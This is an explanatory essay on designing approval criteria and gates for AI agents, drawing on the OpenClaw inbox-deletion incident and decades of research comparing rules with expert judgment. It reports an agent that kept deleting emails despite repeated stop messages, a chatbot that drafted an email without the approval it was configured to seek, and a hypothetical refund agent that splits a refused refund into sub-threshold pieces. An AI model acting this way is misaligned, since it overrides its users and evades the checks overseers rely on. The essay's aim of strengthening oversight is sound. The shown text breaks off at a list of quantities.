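# Writing explicit criteria for human approval of autonomous AI actions

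## What an approval decision involves

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email, spending money, changing files and running commands. Developers often require the agent to ask a person for approval before it takes some of these actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on approval prompts at least some of the time. Approval criteria state in writing which actions need approval and what the person should check before answering.

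### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. Fortune (2026) gave her title at Meta as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, and Krebs on Security (2026) observed that it is most useful when it can access everything its owner does online. Yue directed it to another inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

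The agent started deleting emails. Simon Willison (2026), co-creator of the Django web framework, reproduced Yue's posts on a blog along with her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine, after it had deleted hundreds of emails.

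Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction. A language model works from a context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the chat and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses some of the detail, which is called compaction. Yue had typed her condition into the chat, so it was likely to be lost eventually, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explained. She had run the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but only the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, so the test runs could not have revealed the problem.

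Compaction explains only part of this. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were at most a couple of minutes old, and they didn't work either. Readers pointed out to her that OpenClaw already had a hard-coded "stop" command, which ordinary program code recognises whatever the model is doing, but she had typed other words. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, from the day after her post, add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, and any other wording works only if the model complies.

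An instruction is text that the model may follow, misread or lose, whereas a gate is software outside the model that holds the action until an answer arrives. A model that has lost every instruction still can't get past a gate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concluded from the deletions in Yue's inbox that a request in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. After the deletions, the agent wrote itself a permanent rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". It saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction, so the rule won't be lost that way, but it is still an instruction that the agent may misread or not follow.

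Training a model to ask for approval is better than telling it to, but either way the model can fail to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early web-browsing agent that the company trained to seek confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Across 607 test tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. That figure is nearly two years old, and newer models may do better. Still, when asking depends on the agent, no reviewer sees the cases in which it fails to ask. OpenAI used a different safeguard on some sensitive sites, including email, where it paused the agent automatically whenever the user left the page.

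OpenClaw had a real gate too. The deletions in Yue's screenshot ran as terminal commands, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documents a mechanism that can hold exactly such commands until an operator answers. By default it is off: unless the owner tightens the settings, commands run without prompts. (This doesn't establish how Yue had set up her own copy.)

A setting that mentions approval does not guarantee that the system will wait for it. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking anybody. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. It is worth checking with a harmless action that the system waits before writing any criteria.

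### One request from start to finish

I'll explain the remaining terms using an imaginary shop with invented figures. The shop has a refund agent that reads orders, issues refunds, emails customers and closes accounts. The agent makes 1,000 approval requests a week, and 5 of them would do harm if someone approved them, such as a refund to a fraudster or the closure of the wrong customer's account.

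A customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the order and proposes a $240 refund to the card used for the purchase, but has not yet issued it.

The shop's software now compares the proposal with its trigger criteria. A trigger criterion is a written condition that decides whether an action runs, is blocked or goes to a reviewer. In this shop one of them sends every refund above $100 to a reviewer. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend a fixed order for such checks: prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and a person for whatever is left. The order matters in two ways. An action that matches both a prohibition and a permission stays blocked, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person instead of running. (When users set such conditions for themselves, products often offer them as "allow",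 "ask" and "never" rules.)

The coffee machine refund is over $100, so the software holds it. The refund then becomes an approval request, which is a proposed agent action that waits until someone allows or refuses it. Proposals that don't meet the trigger criteria never become requests, so reviewers can't catch harmful actions among them.

The reviewer then decides in one of two ways. She might use holistic judgment, which means deciding from an overall impression, with no fixed rule for weighing the facts. For example, she might read the customer's message, glance at the order, and allow the refund because it looks like an ordinary breakage. Holistic judgment can be careful and informed, as when a clerk with ten years' experience of refunds is bothered by something in a message but can't say what. Alternatively, the shop might give the reviewer decision criteria, which are written questions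 she must answer before she allows or refuses a refund. Does the amount match what the customer paid? Has the shop already refunded this order? Is the money going back to the card it came from?

If she allows the request, the refund that runs should be the one she saw. She may take minutes or hours to answer, and the proposal can change in the meantime. OpenClaw stores the exact command, its working folder and the session with the request, and rejects the run if any of them differs afterwards. The shop's version would store the order, the amount and the card, so that an approval for a $240 refund could not be used for a $420 one.

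Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach an operator's screen, it uses a fallback setting, which is documented as refusing the command by default. The shop should probably also refuse by default, since money refunded by mistake may be impossible to recover, which is worse than the annoyance of a late refund.

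If she refuses, the software tells the agent, and the wording of that message matters. OpenClaw gives the agent the reason for the denial and states explicitly that the command produced no output, because an agent might otherwise present results from an earlier run as new. A refused agent may also try something else, which is often what the owner wants. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the model in that coding agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or by asking the user, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But the refund agent, refused $240, could propose three refunds of $80 instead. Each is under the shop's $100 approval threshold, so none needs approval, and the customer receives the $240 that the reviewer had just refused.

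### Who gives the answer

The obvious reviewer is the user who set the task, because they know best what they wanted. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file.

This would not work for the refund agent, because the person asking for the action is the customer, who could then approve their own refund. Michael and Roesner argue more generally that a customer-service agent serves many people with different aims, and that if any one person's wishes could set its permissions, that person could use it maliciously. So the shop needs a colleague with authority to approve refunds, an employee whom it trusts to spend its money and who has nothing to gain from the request.

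The third possibility is a model reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or refuses an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced one, a classifier that checks each action before it runs for destructive steps such as the mass deletion of files. Anthropic has since made it the default on several plans, and reports that it matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tried, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. That comparison was with an average user clicking through prompts, but the shop would care more about how a model reviewer compares with a trained employee who has good written questions. Someone would also still have to write the criteria for what the model reviewer should stop.

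### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can make a false approval, which is allowing an action that should have been refused, or a false refusal, which is refusing an action that should have been allowed. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions they refuse out of those they see, so a reviewer who sees 5 harmful actions and refuses 3 has a catch rate of 60%.

In an experiment by Yan, 34 people who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, approving or denying each one. They had a plain description of every action but no checklist. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the person giving the task had asked for. The participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false refusal rate of about 6%.

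An action can overreach without being harmful. In the study, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call dangerous. Excluding that call, the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked rises to about 68%. The other actions were more serious, though, and about a third of participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, or read their private messages, when the task required neither. No real files or messages were at risk, and people might be more careful with their own.

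Suppose the shop's reviewer did about as well as these participants, catching 60% of harmful requests and wrongly refusing 5.9% of harmless ones. An average week would look like this:

| | Allowed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2 (false approvals) | 3 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 936 | 59 (false refusals) | 995 |
| All requests | 938 | 62 | 1,000 |

The reviewer wrongly approves two requests a week, or about a hundred a year. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 59 customers a week, and only 3 of the 62 refusals are correct. Overall accuracy, at 93.9%, doesn't reveal how often each error occurs. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would score 99.5% and catch no harmful requests. The two kinds of error therefore have to be counted separately. Harmful requests are so rare that whether the review is worthwhile depends on a handful of them.

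The borrowed rates probably also make the shop's review look more reliable than it would be. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, so participants regularly saw actions worth refusing. Only one in every 200 requests to the shop's reviewer is harmful, which makes approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when nearly every request is safe, much more likely.

The shop's manager therefore has two questions to answer. The first is which of the agent's actions should go to a reviewer, what the reviewer should have to answer about each, and how those answers should become a yes or a no. The second is whether written criteria would work better than the holistic judgment of the clerk who has handled refunds for ten years. They might not, because a list of questions takes time on every one of the 1,000 requests and may leave out something that would have bothered her.

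## Whether explicit rules beat holistic judgment: the evidence from prediction research

Psychologists have compared fixed rules with expert judgment since the 1920s, mostly on forecasts about people, such as which prisoners will reoffend, which students will get good grades, and which patients will recover. Paul Meehl brought the early studies together in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean holistic judgment by a professional. Statistical prediction is one kind of mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule turns separate answers or measurements into a decision.

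### Collecting facts and combining them

A forecaster has to collect facts and then combine them into an answer. Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that Meehl separated these steps and asked only about the second, whether a person or a formula makes better use of the same facts. The facts could come from anywhere, including a clinician's impression of how a patient behaved.

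An electroshock study from 1941 shows that the two steps are separate. To predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after the treatment, Wittman scored each of them on 30 items. Some items were highly interpretive, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The weights were also a matter of judgment, based on what earlier studies had emphasised, so only the adding up was mechanical. Yet the scale predicted the right outcome, out of five, for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's forecasts were right for about 45%. A reviewer's impressions can evidently be useful to a fixed rule if she records them as separate answers.

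A person who has more information than a formula doesn't necessarily predict better. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They were about as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

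The shop can therefore give the clerk written questions, which changes what she collects, and still let her decide on her overall impression of the answers. It can also have a rule turn her answers into a yes or a no. Most of the evidence in favour of rules is about using a rule to make the decision.

### Where fixed rules did better

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction of health and human behaviour. To be included, a study had to test both methods on the same people and give the formula no information that the judge lacked. In most of the studies, the judge had more information than the formula. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the mechanical methods ranged from a single cut-off to early forms of artificial intelligence.

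Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, but many studies found little difference. In the tally that Grove and Meehl published from the same review, 64 studies clearly favoured the mechanical method, 64 came out about even, and 8 clearly favoured the human judge. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found a substantial mechanical advantage in 33% to 47% of studies and a substantial human advantage in 6% to 16%.

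Experience made little difference to the result, which weakens the case for relying on the clerk's ten years. The human judges also did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. That might matter for approvals, because an agent's request often comes with a fluent explanation of why the action is needed, which could sway a reviewer as a charming candidate sways an interviewer. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these studies was judging an agent.

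*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a second review published by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, reached a similar conclusion. Recht gives its results for 48 predictions: 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured clinicians. The two reviews drew on the same literature, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

Hiring is closer to the shop's problem than psychiatry is, since an employer looks at a file and says yes or no. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies, which covered 25 separate samples of workers and students. Each study put information such as test scores and interview ratings into a formula, then compared its predictions with those of experts who had seen at least roughly the same material.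 The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what later happened, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

| Outcome predicted | Fixed rule | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

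The gap for job performance is large, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations. The other rows deserve more caution. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for another. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it didn't reverse for any. Some individual studies favoured expert judgment. In one from 1964, with only 38 students, faculty ratings predicted achievement much better than the formula did (0.74 against 0.54).

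The main explanation for why experts predict less accurately than a formula that uses the same facts, or fewer, is that experts weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. Researchers can calculate the average weight a judge has given each fact over many decisions and apply those averages to new cases. The resulting formula usually predicts better than the judge it was modelled on. If judges departed from their usual weights because they had spotted something important, the formula should predict worse than they do. Kuncel and colleagues report that such insights typically add little or nothing to what a simple formula already captures.

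The shop clerk might treat a brand-new customer account as a warning sign on Monday, then forget to consider it on Thursday when she has a queue of requests. A rule built from her own habits would count it on both days.

### Where doctors kept up with the rules

The evidence from medical diagnosis is much less favourable to rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies in which doctors and a diagnostic rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. The rules were scores or decision trees that researchers had derived statistically from data on earlier patients. The review included only studies that tested the rule on different patients from those used to develop it.

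The review counted how many patients with the disease each method wrongly cleared as not having it. These missed diagnoses are the equivalent of false approvals. The review separately counted how many patients each method cleared in total, because the rest may face further tests or treatment that many of them don't need.

In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and holistic judgment missed about the same number of diagnoses, and in 9 of those 36 the rule did better by clearing more patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, and in both of those it also raised more false alarms.

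The underlying studies were not very good. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. But one of the most common problems was that researchers may have known a patient's diagnosis when they applied the rule afterwards. That would make the rule look more accurate than it was, so it can't explain why the rules did so poorly.

Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, reviewed 18 years of a leading emergency medicine journal and found 171 articles that evaluated an aid to doctors' decisions. They could find a comparison with doctors' unaided decisions, in the article or elsewhere, for only 21 of these. The aid was superior to the doctors in 2 of the 21. According to ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency physicians, 6 of the aids were clearly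 worse than the doctors and the other 13 were about even. The two superior aids were the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps to decide who needs a scan after a neck injury, and a neural network for patients with chest pain that the magazine considered too unwieldy for widespread use.

Two wins out of 21 is weaker evidence against mechanical combination than it looks. Schriger and colleagues defined an aid broadly enough to include a single laboratory test, and only 48 of the 171 articles concerned formal decision instruments. When a doctor outperforms a blood test, that isn't evidence about how well doctors combine facts. The shop's manager should be more concerned that most researchers who evaluated an aid never checked whether it did better than the people already doing the job.

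### Why the two bodies of research disagree

The two reviews disagree less than their main conclusions suggest, because ties are common in both. Nearly half of the studies in the review by Grove and colleagues were ties. The reviews differ in which side they credit for a tie. Grove and Meehl argued that a tie should count for the formula, since it is generally cheaper than a professional. An emergency doctor, who has to examine the patient anyway, could reasonably say that a rule that only matches her judgment is extra work.

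If explicit rules and holistic judgment perform equally well, whether the shop should use a rule depends on how long it takes to apply. Software can compare two card numbers in almost no time, so that rule could be worth using even if it only matches judgment. A list of questions that adds one minute to each of the 1,000 weekly requests takes about 17 hours of someone's time each week, so it has to outperform judgment to be worth using.

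Another reason is that the older reviews mostly summarized performance with a single measure of accuracy, while Sanders and colleagues looked at both kinds of error. They think the trade-offs in their results mostly reflect different thresholds for how suspicious a case has to look before someone acts on it. A 2005 study of 607 emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, is a clear example. It compared doctors with the Wells score, which adds up points for symptoms and risk factors, at two cut-offs.

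| Method | Patients with a clot correctly flagged | Patients without a clot correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 54% | 76% |
| Wells score, lower cut-off | 79% | 57% |
| Wells score, higher cut-off | 59% | 78% |

At the lower cut-off, the score looks far safer than the doctors but far more wasteful, while at the higher one it is barely distinguishable from them. Both rows describe the same score and the same patients, so someone could support either conclusion by choosing which row to report.

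A much stricter rule for the same condition, tested on 8,138 patients, caught 96% of clots against the doctors' 71%, but correctly cleared only 25% of the people without one. If the shop's reviewer were equally strict, she would refuse about 746 of the 995 harmless requests each week. Before concluding that written criteria have improved her catch rate, the manager should check how many more harmless requests she now refuses, because she might have caught just as many harmful ones if someone had told her to be stricter.

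People's judgments in a study can also depend on whether their decisions have real consequences. In one ankle study, doctors said they would x-ray about 38% of the patients, while the Ottawa ankle rules, a short list of physical signs, would have led to x-rays for 76%. But the doctors probably knew that everyone in the study would get an x-ray anyway, so they could say "no x-ray needed" without risk. In a randomised trial where the decision was real, emergency doctors x-rayed 99.6% of patients, and using the rules reduced this to 79%. The patients differed too, so the two studies are not fully comparable, but the doctors' figure more than doubled while the rules' figure was nearly the same. The same problem affects experiments with simulated agents, such as Yan's.

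The difference that matters most for approval criteria is that in 33 of the 46 comparisons Sanders and colleagues collected, the study had doctors record specific findings on a form before or while they made their judgments. These were often the same findings that went into the rule. In the terms used for the shop, these doctors had something close to decision criteria and then used holistic judgment to combine the answers. Sanders and colleagues suggest that collecting information this systematically may have made the doctors more accurate.

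If so, some of the benefit of rules may come from making people look at the right things, and an organisation could get that benefit without letting a formula decide. But the review can't show how much the forms helped, because its studies did not compare doctors with and without them. The few studies of doctors without forms had mixed results. In one, unaided doctors recognised 76% of deep vein clots while the Wells score flagged 62%, and the doctors also raised fewer false alarms. In another, an algorithm for malaria in Gambian children found 90% of cases, compared with 82% for the doctors, and raised no more false alarms.

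### Whether agent approvals meet the conditions for rules

Recht accepts that rules usually win in Meehl's comparisons, but argues that the way the comparisons are set up nearly guarantees this. Suppose we group past refund requests that are identical on the recorded facts. A rule must treat every request in a group alike because it uses only those facts. Let q be the share of the group that turned out to be harmful. Approving the whole group produces an average loss per request of q times the loss from a false approval. Refusing it produces an average loss of (1 − q) times the loss from a false refusal. The best decision for the group is the one with the smaller average loss, so it depends only on q and the losses from the two kinds of error.

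Suppose a shop has received 200 requests to send a refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and 10 of them were harmful, so q is 5%. If a false approval costs the shop $240 and a false refusal costs $10 in staff time and annoyance, allowing these requests costs an average of $12 each and refusing them costs $9.50, so the shop should refuse them. The break-even point is 4%. If q were 3%, allowing them would cost $7.20 each and refusing them $9.70, so the shop should allow them.

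A reviewer who has only the same recorded facts can't beat this rule on average over those requests. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree to score decisions by their average result, that scoring method determines which procedure is best. In practice, the shop would have to estimate q from past cases and hope it stays the same for new ones, so its rule could still be wrong.

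The argument applies only when there are few possible outcomes. Refunds mostly meet this condition, since the answer is to allow or refuse and the result is harmful or not. The argument fits less well when a coding agent proposes a long script, because the sensible response may be to allow half of it or to ask what it is for. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions like these. The shop also has to learn the outcome. It will probably discover if it has paid a fraudster, but when it refuses a request, it may never learn whether the customer was honest unless someone follows up.

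The facts also have to be machine-readable. The refund amount, the card and the order history already are. Formulas used to be unable to use the customer's message, but language models can now turn text into usable answers, and Recht notes that the definition of machine-readable keeps growing. Overreach is harder to assess this way, because whether an agent needed to read someone's private messages depends on what the person meant by the task, and there may be no record of that. A reviewer could still supply the missing answer herself, as psychiatrists supplied their impressions for Wittman's scale, and let the rule combine it with the other facts.

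Judging decisions by their average results makes sense for a shop that handles 1,000 requests a week, which can add up its losses and weight severe mistakes heavily. But rare, severe mistakes leave few cases to estimate from. The shop has about 260 harmful requests a year, spread over refunds, emails and account closures. Somebody with one inbox, like Summer Yue, has no useful record before the first disaster. A good average also doesn't help the customer whose account the shop wrongly closes, which is Recht's own reason for not leaving the final decision to actuarial methods.

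All this assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht warns that statistical rules go out of date, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about change, at least in hiring, because a simple weighted formula keeps most of its predictive power when the best weights change, unless a factor that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. They know of no such reversal in the hiring literature. Fraudsters, however, try to cause such reversals. Once they learn that refunds under $100 skip review, a request for $95 is no longer reassuring. A new version of the agent could also start making mistakes that the old one never made.

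So refunds fit the conditions fairly well, but open-ended agent work fits them badly. Many approval questions, however, don't require a forecast. Someone can check now whether the amount matches what the customer paid. Recht makes the same distinction with tax credits, where a fixed rule compares a person's income with a threshold and predicts nothing. If the shop's policy is never to refund more than the customer paid, it can refuse a $420 refund on a $240 coffee machine without relying on the 136 studies. The prediction research matters for requests that pass all such checks but might still be harmful.

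### When a reviewer should overrule the criteria

Any fixed rule will sometimes be obviously wrong. Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A statistical table would predict that he will go this Friday, but he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that should ignore the table.

In the shop's version, the rule might block a refund because the money would go to a different card, while the clerk can see in the file that the bank replaced the customer's card after a theft. An override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the criteria, looks clearly right here.

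Meehl accepted that people can notice things that a formula can't, but not that this entitles them to overrule it whenever they feel sure. He proposed collecting the cases in which the clinician said "this one is different" and counting how often the clinician was right. If the formula still did better in those cases, he thought we should ignore the clinician.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, where half the workers left within about three months. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The test was useful, as workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer, allowing for differences between locations and periods.

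The researchers then counted how often each of 445 managers hired someone with a worse rating while someone with a better one was available. Workers hired by a manager whose rate of these exceptions was one standard deviation above average stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information that the test missed, those who made the most exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

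To check whether those managers just had weak green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had first passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate was imprecise. The managers also don't appear to have been trading length of stay for speed, since exceptions brought no noticeable gain in hourly output among the workers for whom it was recorded.

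This is good evidence that people overrule a useful rule too often, but not that they should never overrule it. The study was not a randomised experiment. It also had no record of job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better-rated applicants turned the job down. The jobs were simple, and Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private knowledge to be more useful in skilled, complex work. They warn that banning exceptions would prevent managers who do know something useful from acting on it.

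The evidence from medicine is again more favourable to human discretion. Five of the comparisons collected by Sanders and colleagues tested a rule alone against doctors or paramedics who knew the rule's result and could override it. The rule alone missed more diagnoses in two comparisons, missed about as many but cleared more patients in another two, and did roughly as well in the fifth. The strongest evidence for overrides comes from a study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis. Surgeons who saw the score missed no cases, while the score alone would have missed about one in ten, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In the study of the Canadian C-Spine Rule, however, discretion made paramedics more cautious without any benefit. Both methods caught all 12 injuries among 1,974 people, but the paramedics cleared 38% of patients and the rule alone would have cleared 43%.

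I think the shop should treat overrides differently depending on their direction. Suppose the criteria would allow a refund, but the message bothers the clerk and she can't say why. A false approval costs $240 and a false refusal costs $10, so refusing on a hunch saves the shop money if more than 1 in 25 such requests is harmful. Her hunches do have to be better than chance, since only 1 in 200 of all requests is harmful. Overruling a refusal saves money only if she is right more than 24 times out of 25, so it seems reasonable to ask her for a fact that someone else could verify, like the bank's replacement of the stolen card. If the same fact keeps coming up, it belongs in the criteria.

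The shop can then apply Meehl's test by logging every override with its reason and checking how it turned out. To do this, it has to investigate the refunds she refuses on a hunch, for instance by asking the customer for a photograph of the broken machine, because a wrong refusal looks correct if nobody follows it up.

### Inferring without a direct experiment

None of the prediction studies involved people approving AI agents' actions. Yan's experiment did, but without a checklist, and Anthropic's controlled study compared ordinary users with a model reviewer. Neither shows whether written questions would help.

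A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to three groups and show them all the same requests. The first group would decide freely, the second would answer written questions and then decide freely, and the third would answer the same questions, with a fixed rule determining the decision from their answers. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the questions, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the rule. The diagnostic studies couldn't separate these effects, nor could a two-group experiment comparing "criteria" with "no criteria".

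Until someone has such results, it would be a mistake to expect approvals to improve by the 10% that Grove and colleagues reported. The shop's reviewer is already right on 93.9% of requests, so a 10% gain would put her accuracy above 100%. Her catch rate could improve at the same number of false refusals, but none of the reviews gives a figure that applies to that measure.

The case for a fixed rule is strongest where the answers are plain facts and the shop sees the same kind of request hundreds of times, because inconsistency is then the most likely source of error and a rule removes it. I am less confident in written questions that leave the final decision to the reviewer. They probably help her look at the right things, as the forms may have helped the doctors, but she still has to combine the answers in her head, and people often did worse than a formula at that step. For an unusual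 request, such as a command the agent has never proposed before, there are no past cases to build a rule from, so the reviewer's judgment is the best option available.

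## Deciding which actions need a person

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, says that requiring approval for every action leads people to rubber-stamp requests, while requiring it for none leaves the agent without limits. Good criteria require approval for actions where a person's answer is likely to change what happens.

### The usual trigger criteria

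Most published lists of approval criteria are based mainly on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone could undo it, whether it affects outsiders, whether it involves sensitive data, and whether the task called for it.

OpenAI used reversibility and severity to sort the actions of its early web agent. Before adding safeguards, it ran the model on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The tests date from January 2025, so the error rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the kinds of error are still useful examples.

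The medication reminder is a difficult case for trigger criteria. Creating a reminder is one of the mildest actions an agent can take, and the user can correct it in seconds if they notice. This one was dangerous only because it was about medication, so criteria based only on the type of action would probably allow it without approval.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what other people have done since. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The shop can reopen an account that its agent closed by mistake, but by then the customer may have ordered elsewhere.

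Sensitive data needs its own criterion because reading it looks harmless. The AWS page suggests letting read-only operations proceed without approval, and Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, does the same for files. This is convenient for source code, but in the shop it would let the refund agent browse any customer's history, and anything the agent has read could turn up in a later email it writes. Yan therefore classified actions separately by what they do and by how sensitive the data is, so that reading a bank record counts as both a read and access to financial information.

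The last criterion, whether the task authorised the action, can't be judged from the action alone. Buying $12 of travel insurance, for example, is overreach unless the user asked for it. A model may be able to help judge this. For one part of the experiment described below, Yan gave a model the task, the preceding scene and a neutral description of each of the 18 actions, and let it either allow the action or send it to the user. It sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. Yan ran this only once, on a single scripted day, so the result doesn't show how reliable such sorting would be elsewhere.

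IMDA also suggests requiring human approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its work or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. This could catch harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

### Sorting actions into allow, ask and never

Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, decided how its IT agent should handle each type of ticket by scoring how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

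The question about whether a person could realistically review the action is easy to forget. If the reviewer couldn't tell a good security change from a bad one, sending it to her would add a delay and little else. The case study also shows how much depends on wording. Dayos puts "access requests" in its most automated tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, yet granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. Somebody had to decide where one stops and the other starts. (The company supplied this account itself, and it includes no error rates.)

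The shop's version might look like this:

| Proposed action | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order that the customer is asking about | Allow | The task needs it |
| Read another customer's order | Never | Private data that the task doesn't need |
| Refund up to $100 in total on an order, to the original card | Allow | Small loss |
| Refund more than $100 in total on an order | Ask | Larger loss, hard to recover |
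| Refund to a different card | Ask | Possible fraud |
| Refund more than the customer paid | Never | Against the shop's policy |
| Send a standard email about the order | Allow | The shop has already approved the wording |
| Send an email promising compensation | Ask | An outsider may rely on it |
| Close an account | Ask | Serious harm to the customer if wrong |

The $100 limit now applies to the total refunded on an order, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a refund. When an action matches several rows, the strictest one should apply, as it does in the software Yan built. A $300 refund on a $240 machine therefore stays blocked.

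There are useful options between allowing an action outright and asking a person to approve it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes a middle tier in which the action goes ahead and the software notifies an operator. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Both make sense for actions that someone can undo or stop in time, but if the agent has already paid a fraudster, a notification comes too late to help much.

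Standing permissions can also end up covering more than anyone intended. The first AWS page recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or set of parameters, rather than allowing every future operation of a given type. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again when a command resembles one they have already approved but looks riskier, for example because it fetches the same web page but also writes a file.

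Ordinary program code should apply the criteria wherever it can. If a model decides which requests are low-risk and also reads the customer's message, a fraudster can write a message to influence that decision. AWS therefore recommends that fixed logic make the final decision, with a model's opinion as an optional input. Code can easily compare amounts and card numbers, but a category such as "deletes something" is harder because somebody has to decide which of the agent's tools belong in it.

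Yan had a model make that decision for 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The shop's agent has few enough tools for an employee to label them by hand.

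### When a review is worth its cost

Whether an "ask" rule pays for itself depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that a request is harmful.
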